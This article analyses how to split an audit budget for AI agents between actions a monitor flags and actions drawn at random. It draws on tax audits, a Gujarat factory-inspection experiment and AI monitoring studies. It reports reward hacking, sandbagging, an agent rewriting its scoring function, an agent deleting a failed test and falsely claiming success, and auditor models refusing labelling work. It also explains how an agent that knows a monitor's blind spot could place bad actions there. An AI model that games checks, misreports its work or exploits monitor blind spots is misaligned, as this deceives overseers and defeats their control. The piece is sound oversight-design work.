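# Splitting an audit budget between AI actions a monitor flags and actions drawn at random

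## Why AI actions are audited by sample, and the two ways to choose the sample

Sample auditing of AI agents means checking a small part of what an agent does carefully and leaving the rest to cheaper checks or to none. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. A team can choose which actions to audit by having a cheap automatic checker score them and taking the ones that look worst, or by drawing actions at random. Most teams will want some of each, and the hard part is choosing the proportions. No published experiment seems to have varied those proportions on working agents with human auditors, so much of the evidence comes from older kinds of inspection, especially tax collection, where officials have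 faced a similar choice for decades.

### Why people cannot check everything

Suppose a company's coding agent makes 10,000 code changes a week and its staff can audit 200 of them. These numbers, and all counts based on them, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. If a careful audit takes half an hour, auditing every change would take 5,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 125 people. Auditing 200 changes takes 100 hours, which three people can manage.

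Real companies are in a similar position, though it is hard to establish how much goes unread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper's analysis of leading open-source AI projects is better evidence than one person's remark. It found that code output rose while review comments per line fell. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck for work inside Anthropic.

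Users tend to drift away from approving every action, even when they don't have to study each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval by default, but Anthropic found that newer users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), so they are still watching, but they step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step.

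Having a person approve every action may not be the safer policy, because reviewers tire and then approve whatever comes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes an inverted U, in which safety first rises and then falls as an agent system refers more of its actions to a person. In computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout and that analysts routinely miss critical signals. An *audit budget* should therefore count only the audits that people can do well in a period, not all the approvals they could click through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends fixing a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for this reason.

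Replacing the human auditor with a powerful AI model eases the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model also costs money to run. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations, which initially added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and using the expensive analysis only on the small share that the check flagged.

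### The usual arrangement and its terms

The same two-stage design works for agents. A *monitor*, a cheap automatic checker and often a weaker AI model, reads the actions and gives each a *suspicion score*, which is higher when the action is more likely to be bad. In the example, a corrected spelling in a manual might score 3 out of 100, and a change that sends customer records to an unknown address might score 94. A few actions then go to *audit*, a careful, expensive check of one action by a person or a system. The auditor's findings should lead to a response. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists recalibrating, narrowing what the agent is used for, adding a fixed rule, revising the grading guide and increasing human review. *Risks and Controls* adds the authority to stop the agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back what it did.

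An audit scheme must first define what counts as one *action*. The company in the example counts one code change; another scheme might count a single command or the transcript of a whole working session. Anthropic studied a large random sample of single tool calls (one use of one tool) and noted two problems with this unit. Nobody could reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences, and deployments that make many calls in a row made up a larger share of the sample than of all deployments. Auditors who draw single commands at random will have both problems.

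A *flag* is a score above a cut-off that the team sets, and a flag on a harmless action is a *false alarm*. Suppose the monitor flags a routine password-reset script with a score of 91, and an auditor spends half an hour on it and finds nothing wrong. Because the budget is fixed, that half hour is no longer available for another audit. *Back to Basics* (2026) tells its monitor that only the top 1% of scores reach an auditor, so flagging honest work lets real attacks through just as surely as failing to flag them does.

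A *blind spot* is a kind of bad action that the monitor scores as harmless. For example, two code changes may rest on conflicting assumptions and open a security hole only when combined. A monitor that reads one change at a time will keep giving such changes low scores. The *residual rate* is the share of bad actions among those the monitor did not flag. If it flags 500 of the 10,000 changes and 19 of the other 9,500 are bad, the residual rate is 0.2%.

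A *targeted audit* examines an action because the monitor gave it a high score, while a *random audit* examines an action drawn at random. Suppose the company audits the 150 highest-scoring changes and a random 50 of the remaining 9,850. The *random share* is then 50 out of 200, or 25%. An action's *inclusion probability* is its chance of being audited under the sampling rule. Here it is 100% for the top 150 changes and about 0.5% for each of the others. If all 200 audits went to the highest-scoring changes, the other 9,800 would have an inclusion probability of zero, and bad changes in the monitor's blind spot could recur for years without an auditor ever opening one.

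Finally, the *detection rate* is the share of all bad actions that the scheme both selects for audit and recognises as bad. If 40 changes in a week are bad, 12 of them reach an auditor and the auditors recognise 10, the detection rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. A company can see the 10 and the 12 in its own files but can only estimate the 40, so it may be tempted to quote the more flattering 10 in 12 instead.

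### The case for random audits, and three ways they fail

Agents need to be audited while they work, even if people have thoroughly checked their actions during training or a trial and developers have corrected the problems found. One reason is that nobody can list in advance all the situations a flexible agent will meet, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. Another is that an agent that can confidently distinguish some real working situations from trial ones may behave differently in them, and no amount of checking during the trial would reveal the difference.

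Random audits of deployed actions address both worries. The company draws perhaps 2% of real actions at random (in the example, exactly the 200 it can audit) and has people review them carefully. Because the draw is random, an agent can't tell from the situation whether an action will be checked. An agent that misbehaves *often* can stay unnoticed only if its bad actions look acceptable to the auditors. Otherwise the auditors will sooner or later find more bad actions than they expected.

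This seems to me-too simple an argument to dispute as far as it goes, but it leaves three ways to fail.

An auditor may examine a bad action and not recognise it. Even trained tax inspectors can miss a lot. According to the OECD's *Gestion du risque d'indiscipline fiscale* (2004), the US tax authority concluded after its random audits of 1976 that for each dollar of undeclared income its inspectors had detected, they had missed another 2.28 dollars, and it scaled up later estimates to match. That figure does not carry over to AI audits, because an agent's code may be harder or easier to judge than a shopkeeper's books, but we still need to ask how much auditors miss. Changing how the audit budget is split cannot fix this failure, because it happens after the actions are selected. Better evidence may help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that reviewing outputs alone misses errors,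 which is a reason to give auditors the record of how the agent worked as well as the finished code.

A random sample may also miss the bad actions altogether. If an agent can do irreparable damage in 20 actions and the company audits 2% of actions at random, the chance of auditing at least one of the 20 is about one in three. Random audits are therefore weak against harms that a handful of actions can cause, and better suited to harms that build up over many actions.

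The audit can also come too late. Many copies of an agent may act within the same hour, and even if the sample includes some of their bad actions, the damage may be done before anyone finishes reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a checkpoint placed after an irreversible step can only document the result. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible. If that is right, there would be time to correct most mistakes, and it would be feasible to hold the few irreversible calls until they had been audited. However, the estimate relied on Claude's own classification of the calls, made with limited information about their later effects.

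An audit scheme can have both failures, and fixing either one would help. Suppose an agent needs 10 bad actions to cause a disaster, each has a one-in-five chance of reaching an auditor, and the auditor recognises a bad action one time in four. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one of the 10 is about 40%. Recognising every bad action that reached an auditor would raise that to 89%, while sending every bad action to an auditor would raise it to 94%.

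In a targeted audit, the monitor reads every action and sends the most suspicious ones to the auditors, so a rare bad action that stands out is almost certain to be audited, instead of having one chance in 50. If the monitor flags far more actions than usual, the company can also suspend the agent before any single audit is complete. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built a version in which rules that need little computation pick out pending actions and an AI auditor examines them before they take effect. In two simulated case studies, it flagged every attack run while cutting the auditor's token use (the volume of text it had to process) by more than 80%. The result is encouraging about saving computation, but it is weaker evidence that the system would catch new kinds of bad action, because the researchers had tuned the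 rules and the auditor's instructions on training data that such actions may not resemble.

### Three purposes that pull the split apart

How the company should divide its 200 audits depends on what it wants from them.

An auditor who wants to catch bad actions should favour those the monitor flags, provided the monitor does better than chance. Random audits mostly find nothing. Ireland's tax authority audits some 400 randomly drawn taxpayers a year. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Random Audit Programme* reports that between 67% and 72% of these audits brought in no extra tax, and acknowledges that they divert staff from risk-based audits with a higher expected yield. Random audits of AI agents would probably find problems even less often, because bad actions are likely to be much rarer than under-declared tax. With 20 bad changes among 10,000, a random sample of 200 would contain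 fewer than one on average. Bodkin and colleagues, who propose audits that test whether staff understand AI-written work, also hold that risk cues become important for early detection when failures are uncommon.

Deterrence instead requires that the agent be unable to predict which actions will escape audit. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-running personal agents, assigns audits at random on the ground that predictable audits are equivalent to no audits for an agent that games its incentives. Auditing the actions that the monitor scores highest can also deter, but if the agent has learned of a blind spot in the monitor, only random audits pose any risk to it there. How much of the budget deterrence justifies spending on random audits is uncertain. Taxpayers know that audits exist and fear fines, but whether an agent's behaviour responds similarly to the odds of an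 audit depends on its training and on what follows a finding. Tax experience therefore carries over less to deterrence than to the other two purposes.

Measurement, or estimating how common bad actions are, requires every action to have a known, nonzero chance of being audited. In a uniform draw of 200 from 10,000, each audited action represents 50. Targeted audits can't be scaled up this way because the monitor picked those actions for being unusual. This part of the tax experience carries over to AI because it depends on the arithmetic of sampling, not on anyone's motives. Random audits also test the monitor itself. If they find bad actions as often as targeted audits do, the monitor's scores don't help find them. The OECD tabulated how nine tax authorities used random audits. Eight used them to validate their risk models, five to measure compliance and three to deter noncompliance. These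 authorities had chosen to answer a survey, so the counts show what officials intended more than what works.

A random sample easily loses its value for measurement. The Irish authority's earlier programme chose its cases at random, but district offices then screened them, which reintroduced risk assessment, so the results could no longer be used to estimate overall non-compliance. The authority relaunched the programme in 2005 with fully random selection. By mid-2009 it had still not finished the audits for any year since the relaunch and had not evaluated the results overall. A company that sets aside 50 random audits a week but lets urgent flagged cases delay them will end up with a similar gap in its random audit results.

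## What targeted and random audits each catch

Targeted audits find most of the bad actions that the monitor can recognise and none of those it cannot. Random audits can find both kinds, but they seldom find anything unless the agent misbehaves often.

### Working down the ranking

To pick its targeted audits, the company sorts the week's 10,000 code changes by suspicion score and starts at the top. A language model can produce the score from a single prompt, such as the one in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect *reward hacking* (cheating to get a good score on a task instead of doing it as intended). The model reads the transcript of a working session, writes out its reasoning and estimates, from 0 to 100, the probability that the user would want the session flagged as a possible reward hack. These percentages needn't be accurate to be useful for ranking. If the monitor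 halved them all, the order would stay the same and the auditors would get the same 200 changes.

The order of the scores does matter, and a standard measure of it is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had begun to use AI monitors and had no way to check that they worked. It therefore built a dataset called MALT from 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. On the transcripts that people had reviewed by hand, the best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on purpose.

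An AUROC averages over the whole ranking, though, and the company can afford to audit only the top 2%. It needs a curve that gives the share of bad changes in the top 100, the top 200 and so on. Suppose that in one week the agent makes 100 bad changes that the monitor can recognise, and that the auditors recognise every bad change they open. An invented curve might run like this:

| Highest-scoring changes audited | Share of recognisable bad changes found | Finds per 10 audits since the row above |
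|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 5.8 |
| 160 | 66% | 1.3 |
| 200 | 70% | 1.0 |

The first 100 audits find 58 bad changes, the next 60 find eight, and the last 40 find four.

The yield falls as auditors move down the list because the monitor ranks the changes most likely to be bad first. Almost any monitor would put a change that sends customer records to an unknown address near the top. Changes that handle passwords or delete files rank lower. These may be bad but usually aren't, and the deeper the auditors go, the more of them they open for each real problem. If changes 101 to 160 regularly turned out worse than the first 100, the company should audit them first.

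The company could not work out these percentages from its own records, but it could see how quickly problems become rarer as it audits down the list. Real curves may also be less regular than this one, because a harmless routine that always scores in the nineties, such as the password-reset script, can take up many of the top places on the list.

The curve leaves out bad changes that the monitor doesn't recognize. Suppose the agent also makes 50 bad changes that open a security hole only in combination, and the monitor scores each at 2 or 3 out of 100, far below the scores of the top 200. The detection rate is then 70 in 150, or 47%, instead of 70%, but the week's audit records would look the same.

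Some bad behaviour escapes only because the monitor judges each step alone, and a better rule for combining scores can reveal it. Zhang and colleagues used a rule that lets suspicion accumulate over a run, which added eight detections and one false alarm on their test runs. That is a good trade, though it may look better than it would in practice. They suggest that future tests include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which are likely to set off more false alarms.

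### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose the company sets a cut-off at which the monitor flags 85% of the recognisable bad changes and 5% of the harmless ones. These rates are realistic for a good monitor, because METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts when it fixed the false-alarm rate at 5%. Leaving the blind spot aside, the monitor flags 85 of the 100 bad changes and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The auditors then have 580 flags to review, about six in seven of them false.

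The monitor in this example is 17 times likelier to flag a bad change than a harmless one, which sounds impressive, but there are 99 harmless changes for every bad one. In general, let *b* be the share of actions that are bad (the *base rate*), *d* the share of bad actions that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. The share of flags that are true is then

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

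If the week had 10 bad changes instead of 100, less than 2% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct when 1% of changes are bad, the monitor would have to flag less than 0.9% of harmless changes while still catching 85% of the bad ones. METR saw significant room for improvement in this situation, where a team can accept only very few false alarms.

Lowering the monitor's cut-off catches more bad actions but also raises more false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured missed misbehaviour and false alarms on 3,010 test samples from question answering, code generation and reasoning, with each case of misbehaviour paired with a harmless one. Most AI monitors that missed less also raised more false alarms. This trade-off didn't explain all the differences between monitors, since open-source models missed significantly more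 misbehaviour. A company may therefore gain more from changing its monitor than from adjusting the cut-off.

A dataset built for testing monitors can make false alarms look rarer than they will be in real use. Of the 2,690 transcripts that people reviewed for MALT, 1,676 (62%) contained one of the behaviours on METR's list. A monitor with the rates in the example would raise about 1,425 true flags and 51 false ones on these transcripts, so 97% of its flags would be true. METR warns that these frequencies are not a meaningful measure of how often agents misbehave. A company may see the same two error rates with its own agents, but it certainly won't see the same share of true flags.

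The base rate has to come from real work, and few figures are available. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions by the research organisation Transluce, found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overselling success, each in around 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the whole set of tests had been converted. If 2% of the company's 10,000 actions were bad, the monitor would raise 170 true flags and 490 false ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be true. However, the Transluce figure counts whole sessions. A session can contain dozens of code changes of which only one is bad, so the rate for single changes is probably lower.

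At half an hour each, 580 audits would take 290 hours, nearly three times the budget. The company is better off ranking the changes and auditing only the top 200, which amounts to a stricter cut-off. On the invented curve, those 200 include 70 bad changes and 130 harmless ones, so the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 1.3%, but the company misses 15 bad changes it would otherwise have found. Most targeted audits still find nothing wrong. Auditors should expect this, and a manager who treats a false alarm as evidence that the monitor is broken will usually be wrong.

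### Whether AI auditors can sort the flags

A more capable AI model might be able to separate the true flags from the false ones before a person sees them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested how well such models judge agent transcripts. They reran METR's tests on MALT with two models METR had used (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Every model recognised one blatant case, in which an agent had altered the function that scored its work so that it always passed.

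Hall and Thompson also found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to review. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This ratio depends on the share of transcripts that are bad. An auditor that catches 98% of bad transcripts (the news report's figure for reward hacking) and flags 5% of harmless ones would produce that ratio if about one transcript in 30 were bad. If one in 1,000 were bad, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real catch.

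The catch rates probably overstate how well auditors would detect subtler misbehavior. MALT contains only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. Most of its sandbagging examples come from models that researchers told to sabotage a task. The researchers then edited the instruction out of the models' written reasoning. METR describes the prompted examples as often obvious and says that agents may be capable of subtler strategies. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but the training had not taught the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

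Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't look like a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but do look extremely useful for estimating how common it is on average. If a company knows that its monitor flags 85% of bad changes and 5% of harmless ones, it can work back from 580 flags to 100 bad changes without knowing which flags are true. But when bad changes are rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the monitor actually flags 6% of harmless changes, it will raise 679 flags, and a company that still assumes 5% will infer 224 bad changes instead of 100. An AI auditor can therefore help to measure common behaviour, but for rare behaviour the company needs careful audits of a random sample to check the auditor's error rates.

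AI auditors sometimes refuse the job. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both declined to label the transcripts. In Zhang and colleagues' selective audit, the AI provider's safety filter rejected 15 of the 347 requests, and 14 of those 15 came from unsafe runs. A company should therefore send refused actions to a person, because dropping them from its ranking or scoring them as zero may discard some of its best leads.

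### How often a random draw finds something

The chance that random audits catch a bad action doesn't depend on its suspicion score. Let *p* be the action's inclusion probability, and let *a* be the chance that the auditor recognises it as bad after opening it. The scheme catches that action only if both things happen, with probability *ap*, so the action escapes with probability 1 − *ap*. If the agent takes *k* bad actions and each escapes independently of the others, they all escape with probability (1 − *ap*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

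1 − (1 − *ap*)^*k*.

Suppose that every bad action is in the monitor's blind spot, so that targeted audits find none of them, and that auditors recognise whatever they open (*a* = 1). With 10,000 changes in the week, the chances are:

| Random audits | Inclusion probability | Chance of finding a single bad action (*k* = 1) | Chance of finding at least one of 50 (*k* = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
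| 40 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 40% |
| 200 | 2% | 2% | 64% |

Random audits thus work against repeated misconduct but hardly at all against a single act. Even if the company spent its entire budget on them, an agent that did one terrible thing would have a 98% chance of not being caught. An agent that makes 50 bad changes every week will probably be caught within two weeks if all 200 weekly audits are random. With only 40 random audits a week, the chance of catching it at least once in ten weeks is still about 87%.

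The chance of finding at least one bad action depends almost entirely on the number the company can expect to find, which is *k* times *a* times *p*. If it expects to find one, the chance is about 63%; if it expects three, about 95%. Since only the product matters, an auditor who recognises half of the bad actions does as well as one who recognises them all but has time for half as many audits. Random audits therefore do well against behaviour as common as that in the Transluce sessions. If 2% of the company's actions were bad, 200 random audits would include four bad ones on average and have a 98% chance of including at least one.

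Bodkin and colleagues did the same calculation for audits of people's understanding. Their auditors question the staff responsible for an AI-written research contribution, and the contribution fails if it has an important part that nobody can explain. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one. At 10% it takes 44 audits, and at 5% it takes 90. The calculation assumes that the auditors choose at random and that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

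A failure rate of 25% is believable for tired people who no longer read the code they approve, which is the systematic loss of understanding that Bodkin and colleagues want to detect, but it would be extraordinary for bad actions by an agent. The same formula gives 459 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one bad action at a rate of 1%, and about 4,600 at 0.1%, which would take the company's whole audit budget for 23 weeks. Seventeen audits are therefore too few for checking agents. Finding one bad action also reveals little about the true rate, and interpreting a run of clean audits requires confidence bounds.

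The assumption most likely to fail is that auditors recognise each bad action independently of the others. Suppose they recognise a quarter of the bad actions they open. If they have a one-in-four chance each time, because they are sometimes rushed and sometimes careful, then 200 random audits a week give the company a 92% chance of catching an agent that takes 500 bad actions over ten weeks. But auditors might instead always recognise one of four kinds of bad action and never recognise the other three. If the agent uses only one kind, and is equally likely to use any of the four, the chance of catching it can't exceed 25%, however long the audits go on.

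There is some evidence for this more worrying version. METR thinks some sandbagging is probably undetectable from transcripts. If so, *a* is zero for an auditor who has only the transcript, and no number of audits will help. AI auditors can also repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had roughly 1,300 transcripts to read and spent about $400,000 on AI analysis. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models METR used, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent in the transcript it was reviewing". A company that suspects such a shared weakness would gain more from a different auditor or better records than from a larger sample.

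The monitor's curve and the auditor's *a* can both change if the agent adapts. Gans and Holden (2026) argue in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that stronger auditing causes the violations it doesn't deter to be better hidden.

### What delay does to these chances

The formula gives the chance that the company ever finds a bad action, but finding one helps much more before the damage is complete. Suppose the agent makes 10 bad changes each working day, all in the monitor's blind spot, and the company spends its whole budget on random audits. On average, the first bad change in the sample will be the 50th that the agent makes, at the end of the first week. If auditors take two weeks to review it, the agent will have made another 100 by then, for a total of 150.

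Doubling the number of audits would reduce the total to about 125 but take another 100 hours of work each week. Cutting the delay from two weeks to two days would reduce the total to about 70 with the same 200 audits. A company with a long backlog should therefore probably clear it before increasing its sample.

When there is a deadline, only the bad actions that auditors can review in time count towards *k*. Suppose the same agent makes 150 bad changes over three weeks, and by the end they add up to a serious security hole. If 2% of them are audited, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. But if audits run two weeks behind, auditors will have reached only the first week's changes by the end of the third week, so *k* is 50 and the chance falls to 64%.

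To stop a single harmful change in time, the company can make the random draw as soon as the agent proposes a change and hold the selected changes until someone has audited them. Each held change would wait at least half an hour, and 98% of changes would not wait at all. But this would have only a 2% chance of stopping a single harmful change in the blind spot.

Targeted audits let the company hold the worst-looking changes immediately, because the monitor scores each change within seconds. This advantage disappears if the held changes join a two-week queue and impatient staff start releasing them without reading them.

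### What happened when inspectors in Gujarat chose at random

The best field evidence comparing random and targeted inspection comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator, which had too few inspectors for the number of polluting plants and normally chose which ones to visit. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random.

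The sample was 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. According to J-PAL's project summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the researchers randomly assigned 481 plants to the extra inspections and 479 to a comparison group. Each plant in the first group was to receive at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, for an average of about three a year. Teams of one environmental engineer and one scientist carried out the inspections.

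Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), in a working paper with the same title, reported that plants in the programme's inspected group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But these plants improved their compliance only slightly, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. The regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters (plants that emitted at least five times the legal limit) or to impose costly penalties.

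The researchers' explanation is that the random inspections mostly went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten inspections a year, while half of the plants got fewer than one. To separate the effect of extra inspections from the effect of choosing them at random, Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of how the regulator targets plants and used it to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times more than the same number assigned at random.

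The evidence for the slight rise in compliance is strong because it comes directly from a randomised comparison. The evidence for the threefold difference is weaker. No group of plants received extra inspections chosen by the regulator, so the figure depends on the model. It is still consistent with what the inspectors found, and with the general point that even a poor ranking can be valuable. Duflo and colleagues describe the regulator's information about pollution as poor and conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

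The experiment suggests that the number of citations is a poor measure of how well a company's audits of an AI agent are working. Random audits may look productive because they find many small faults, while the worst behaviour continues. The experiment also gives good reason to doubt that a budget spent mostly on random audits would prevent much harm, as long as the monitor can recognise the serious cases.

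The case for random audits is stronger with AI than it was in Gujarat, for several reasons. Plants that pollute heavily tend to keep doing so, and inspectors know their locations and histories. The regulator could misjudge a dirty plant, but there is no sign that it systematically rated one whole kind of heavy polluter as clean, which is the error a monitor with a blind spot makes. Catching one plant also deals with only that plant, whereas many copies of an agent may share the same fault, so an auditor who finds one bad change may enable the company to correct them all. The Gujarat estimates do not include this benefit of random inspection.

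Other differences may make random audits less useful for agents than for plants. Plants, like taxpayers, faced penalties, which may not deter an agent. An inspector can find a plant's pollution on almost any working day, but an auditor has to open the particular change in which an agent misbehaved, so a random audit of an agent is much more likely to find nothing.

Besides producing abatement, the random inspections tested the regulator's judgement, much as random audits test a monitor. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate key parts of their model, including how well the regulator's choices tracked pollution.

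## Choosing the split

The company has the right split when the last audit on each side is worth the same. If one more random audit would do more good than the least useful targeted audit, the company should replace that targeted audit with a random one, and keep doing so until the two are worth the same or one side has none left. An audit's value depends on how the agent behaves, and the simplest case is an agent that ignores the audits.

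### An agent that does not adapt

Suppose the agent takes one bad action, and let *q* be the probability that this action lies in the monitor's blind spot. The company is thinking of moving 40 of its 200 targeted audits to a random draw. On the invented curve, giving up those 40 lowers its chance of catching a recognisable action from 70% to 66%, or about 0.1 percentage points per audit. In return, its chance of catching an action in the blind spot rises from zero to 0.4%, or about 0.01 points per audit. The two sides balance when

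(1 − *q*)*s* = *q*/*N*,

where *s* is the chance that the last targeted audit catches a recognisable action (here 0.001) and *N* is the number of changes in the random draw (here 9,840). The solution is a *q* of about 0.9. Unless the company is at least 90% sure that the bad action is of a kind its monitor can't see, it should leave the 40 audits where they are.

Moving more audits takes even more confidence, because the audits higher up the list are worth more. Moving another 60 is worthwhile only if *q* is above 93%, and moving the last 100 only if it is above 98%. Differences in harm can shift these thresholds a lot. If an action in the blind spot would do ten times as much damage as a recognisable one, it is worth moving the first 40 audits once *q* passes about 49%.

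The best split can change if the agent repeats its bad actions. The next table shows how large *q* must be for moving the 40 audits to be worthwhile, if the company wants to catch the agent at least once and all the agent's bad actions are of one kind, either recognisable or in the blind spot.

| Bad actions in the week | Threshold for *q* if their scores are independent | Threshold for *q* if they all score alike |
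|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 49% | 75% |
| 5 | 9% | 62% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 40% |
| 50 | practically 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column is the safer guide because near-copies of one fault will probably get near-identical scores, in which case they all reach the top 160 or all miss it. In the middle column, recognisable misconduct is almost always caught if it is repeated. If each of five bad changes has an independent 66% chance of reaching the top 160, all five will escape the targeted audits less than once in 200 weeks, so the company loses almost nothing by doing 40 fewer of those audits.

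The last row of that column may look odd, since it means that random audits pay even when there is no blind spot. The reason is that a recognisable kind of misconduct can still score just below the cut-off. Targeted audits then miss all 50 actions, while the random draw has 50 chances to hit one. For 50 actions that score alike, the chances of catching at least one are:

| Targeted audits | Random audits | If the kind is recognisable | If it is in the blind spot |
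|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 70% | 0% |
| 160 | 40 | 72% | 18% |
| 100 | 100 | 75% | 40% |
| 0 | 200 | 64% | 64% |

An even split beats both of the rows above it, whatever *q* is. It also beats a fully random scheme unless *q* is above about 32%. At a *q* of 20%, the four rows give overall chances of 56%, 62%, 68% and 64%. These numbers depend on the company's curve, but a mixture should still do well with a different curve as long as it flattens out and the agent repeats itself often.

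All this assumes that finding one bad change is enough, which is reasonable if the company can then search for the other copies, correct the fault in the agent or train the monitor to recognise such changes. If the auditors must find and reverse each bad change separately, the company should aim to find as many as possible, and targeted audits find far more. In the week with 100 recognisable bad changes and 50 in the blind spot, the last 40 targeted audits find four, while 40 random audits would find about a third of one on average.

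Before choosing a split, the company should ask how many bad actions it would take to do serious harm. If one or two would be enough, random audits will hardly ever help, and the company should put its effort into targeting and into blocking dangerous actions. If it would take dozens, a substantial random share adds protection while giving up little. Most companies face both kinds of harm and could reasonably choose a split between the second and third rows of the table.

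The hardest input to estimate is *q*. Targeted audits can't measure it because they never reach the blind spot, so a company that has done no random audits has to rely on judgement. Teams will probably tend to set it too low, because they have seen only the misconduct their monitor flagged.

### An agent that knows the blind spot

Now suppose that the agent knows exactly what the monitor misses, and can do as much harm there as anywhere else. It will put every bad action in the blind spot. The chance of catching it then depends on the random audits alone, so a company that guards only against this worst case should push almost its whole budget into the random draw. With all 200 audits there, it has a 2% chance of catching a single action. (Keeping back 20 audits for the highest scores would cost it only 0.2 points, so even a strict pessimist might keep a few.)

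For a single bad action, this is a very poor trade. The company raises its worst-case chance of catching the action from zero to 2%, but lowers its chance of catching a recognisable one from 70% to 2%. If the agent turns out to be careless rather than cunning, the company will have lost most of its protection. For 50 bad actions the trade is much better, because the worst-case chance of catching at least one rises from zero to 64%. But an agent that knows this much may also know to take only a few bad actions.

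Assuming the worst case means setting *q* at 100%, which the company rarely has grounds to do. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent knows the blind spot and exploits it, and that otherwise the agent is merely faulty, with only 10% of its faults in the blind spot. Then *q* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. According to the first table, that is far too low to justify moving 40 audits against a single action, but high enough to justify it against 50. A company that is uncertain about the agent therefore still needs the marginal rule, and will usually end up with a mixture of flagged and random audits.

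The agent may be uncertain too. Suppose it believes a trick is invisible to the monitor but allows a 10% chance that it is wrong. If the company targets all 200 audits, the agent should put its risk of detection at 10% of 70%, or 7%. If the company draws all 200 at random, the risk is only 2%. Targeted audits can therefore deter the agent more even when the monitor can't see the trick, as long as the agent thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that it can. This is a good reason to keep the monitor's instructions and scores from the agent, but it doesn't justify dropping random audits, because targeted audits will never catch an agent that takes the risk and turns out to be right.

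Mixing targeted and random audits also makes sense if an agent can do less harm in the monitor's blind spot than outside it. For example, an agent might steal a whole customer database in one conspicuous change, or a fraction of it in a change that the monitor can't see. If the agent picks whichever option does more expected harm before anyone notices, the company should make the two equally attractive. On the invented curve, 100 targeted and 100 random audits do this when the hidden option does 42% as much harm as the conspicuous one, and 160 targeted and 40 random audits do it at 34%. Below about 30%, the agent prefers the conspicuous option even against 200 targeted audits, so the company has no reason to make any of them random.

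A company unsure of these percentages should err towards targeting, at least for single actions. One targeted audit too many lowers protection in the blind spot by about 0.01 points, but one too few lowers protection on the conspicuous option by at least ten times as much.

### How large a loss deters

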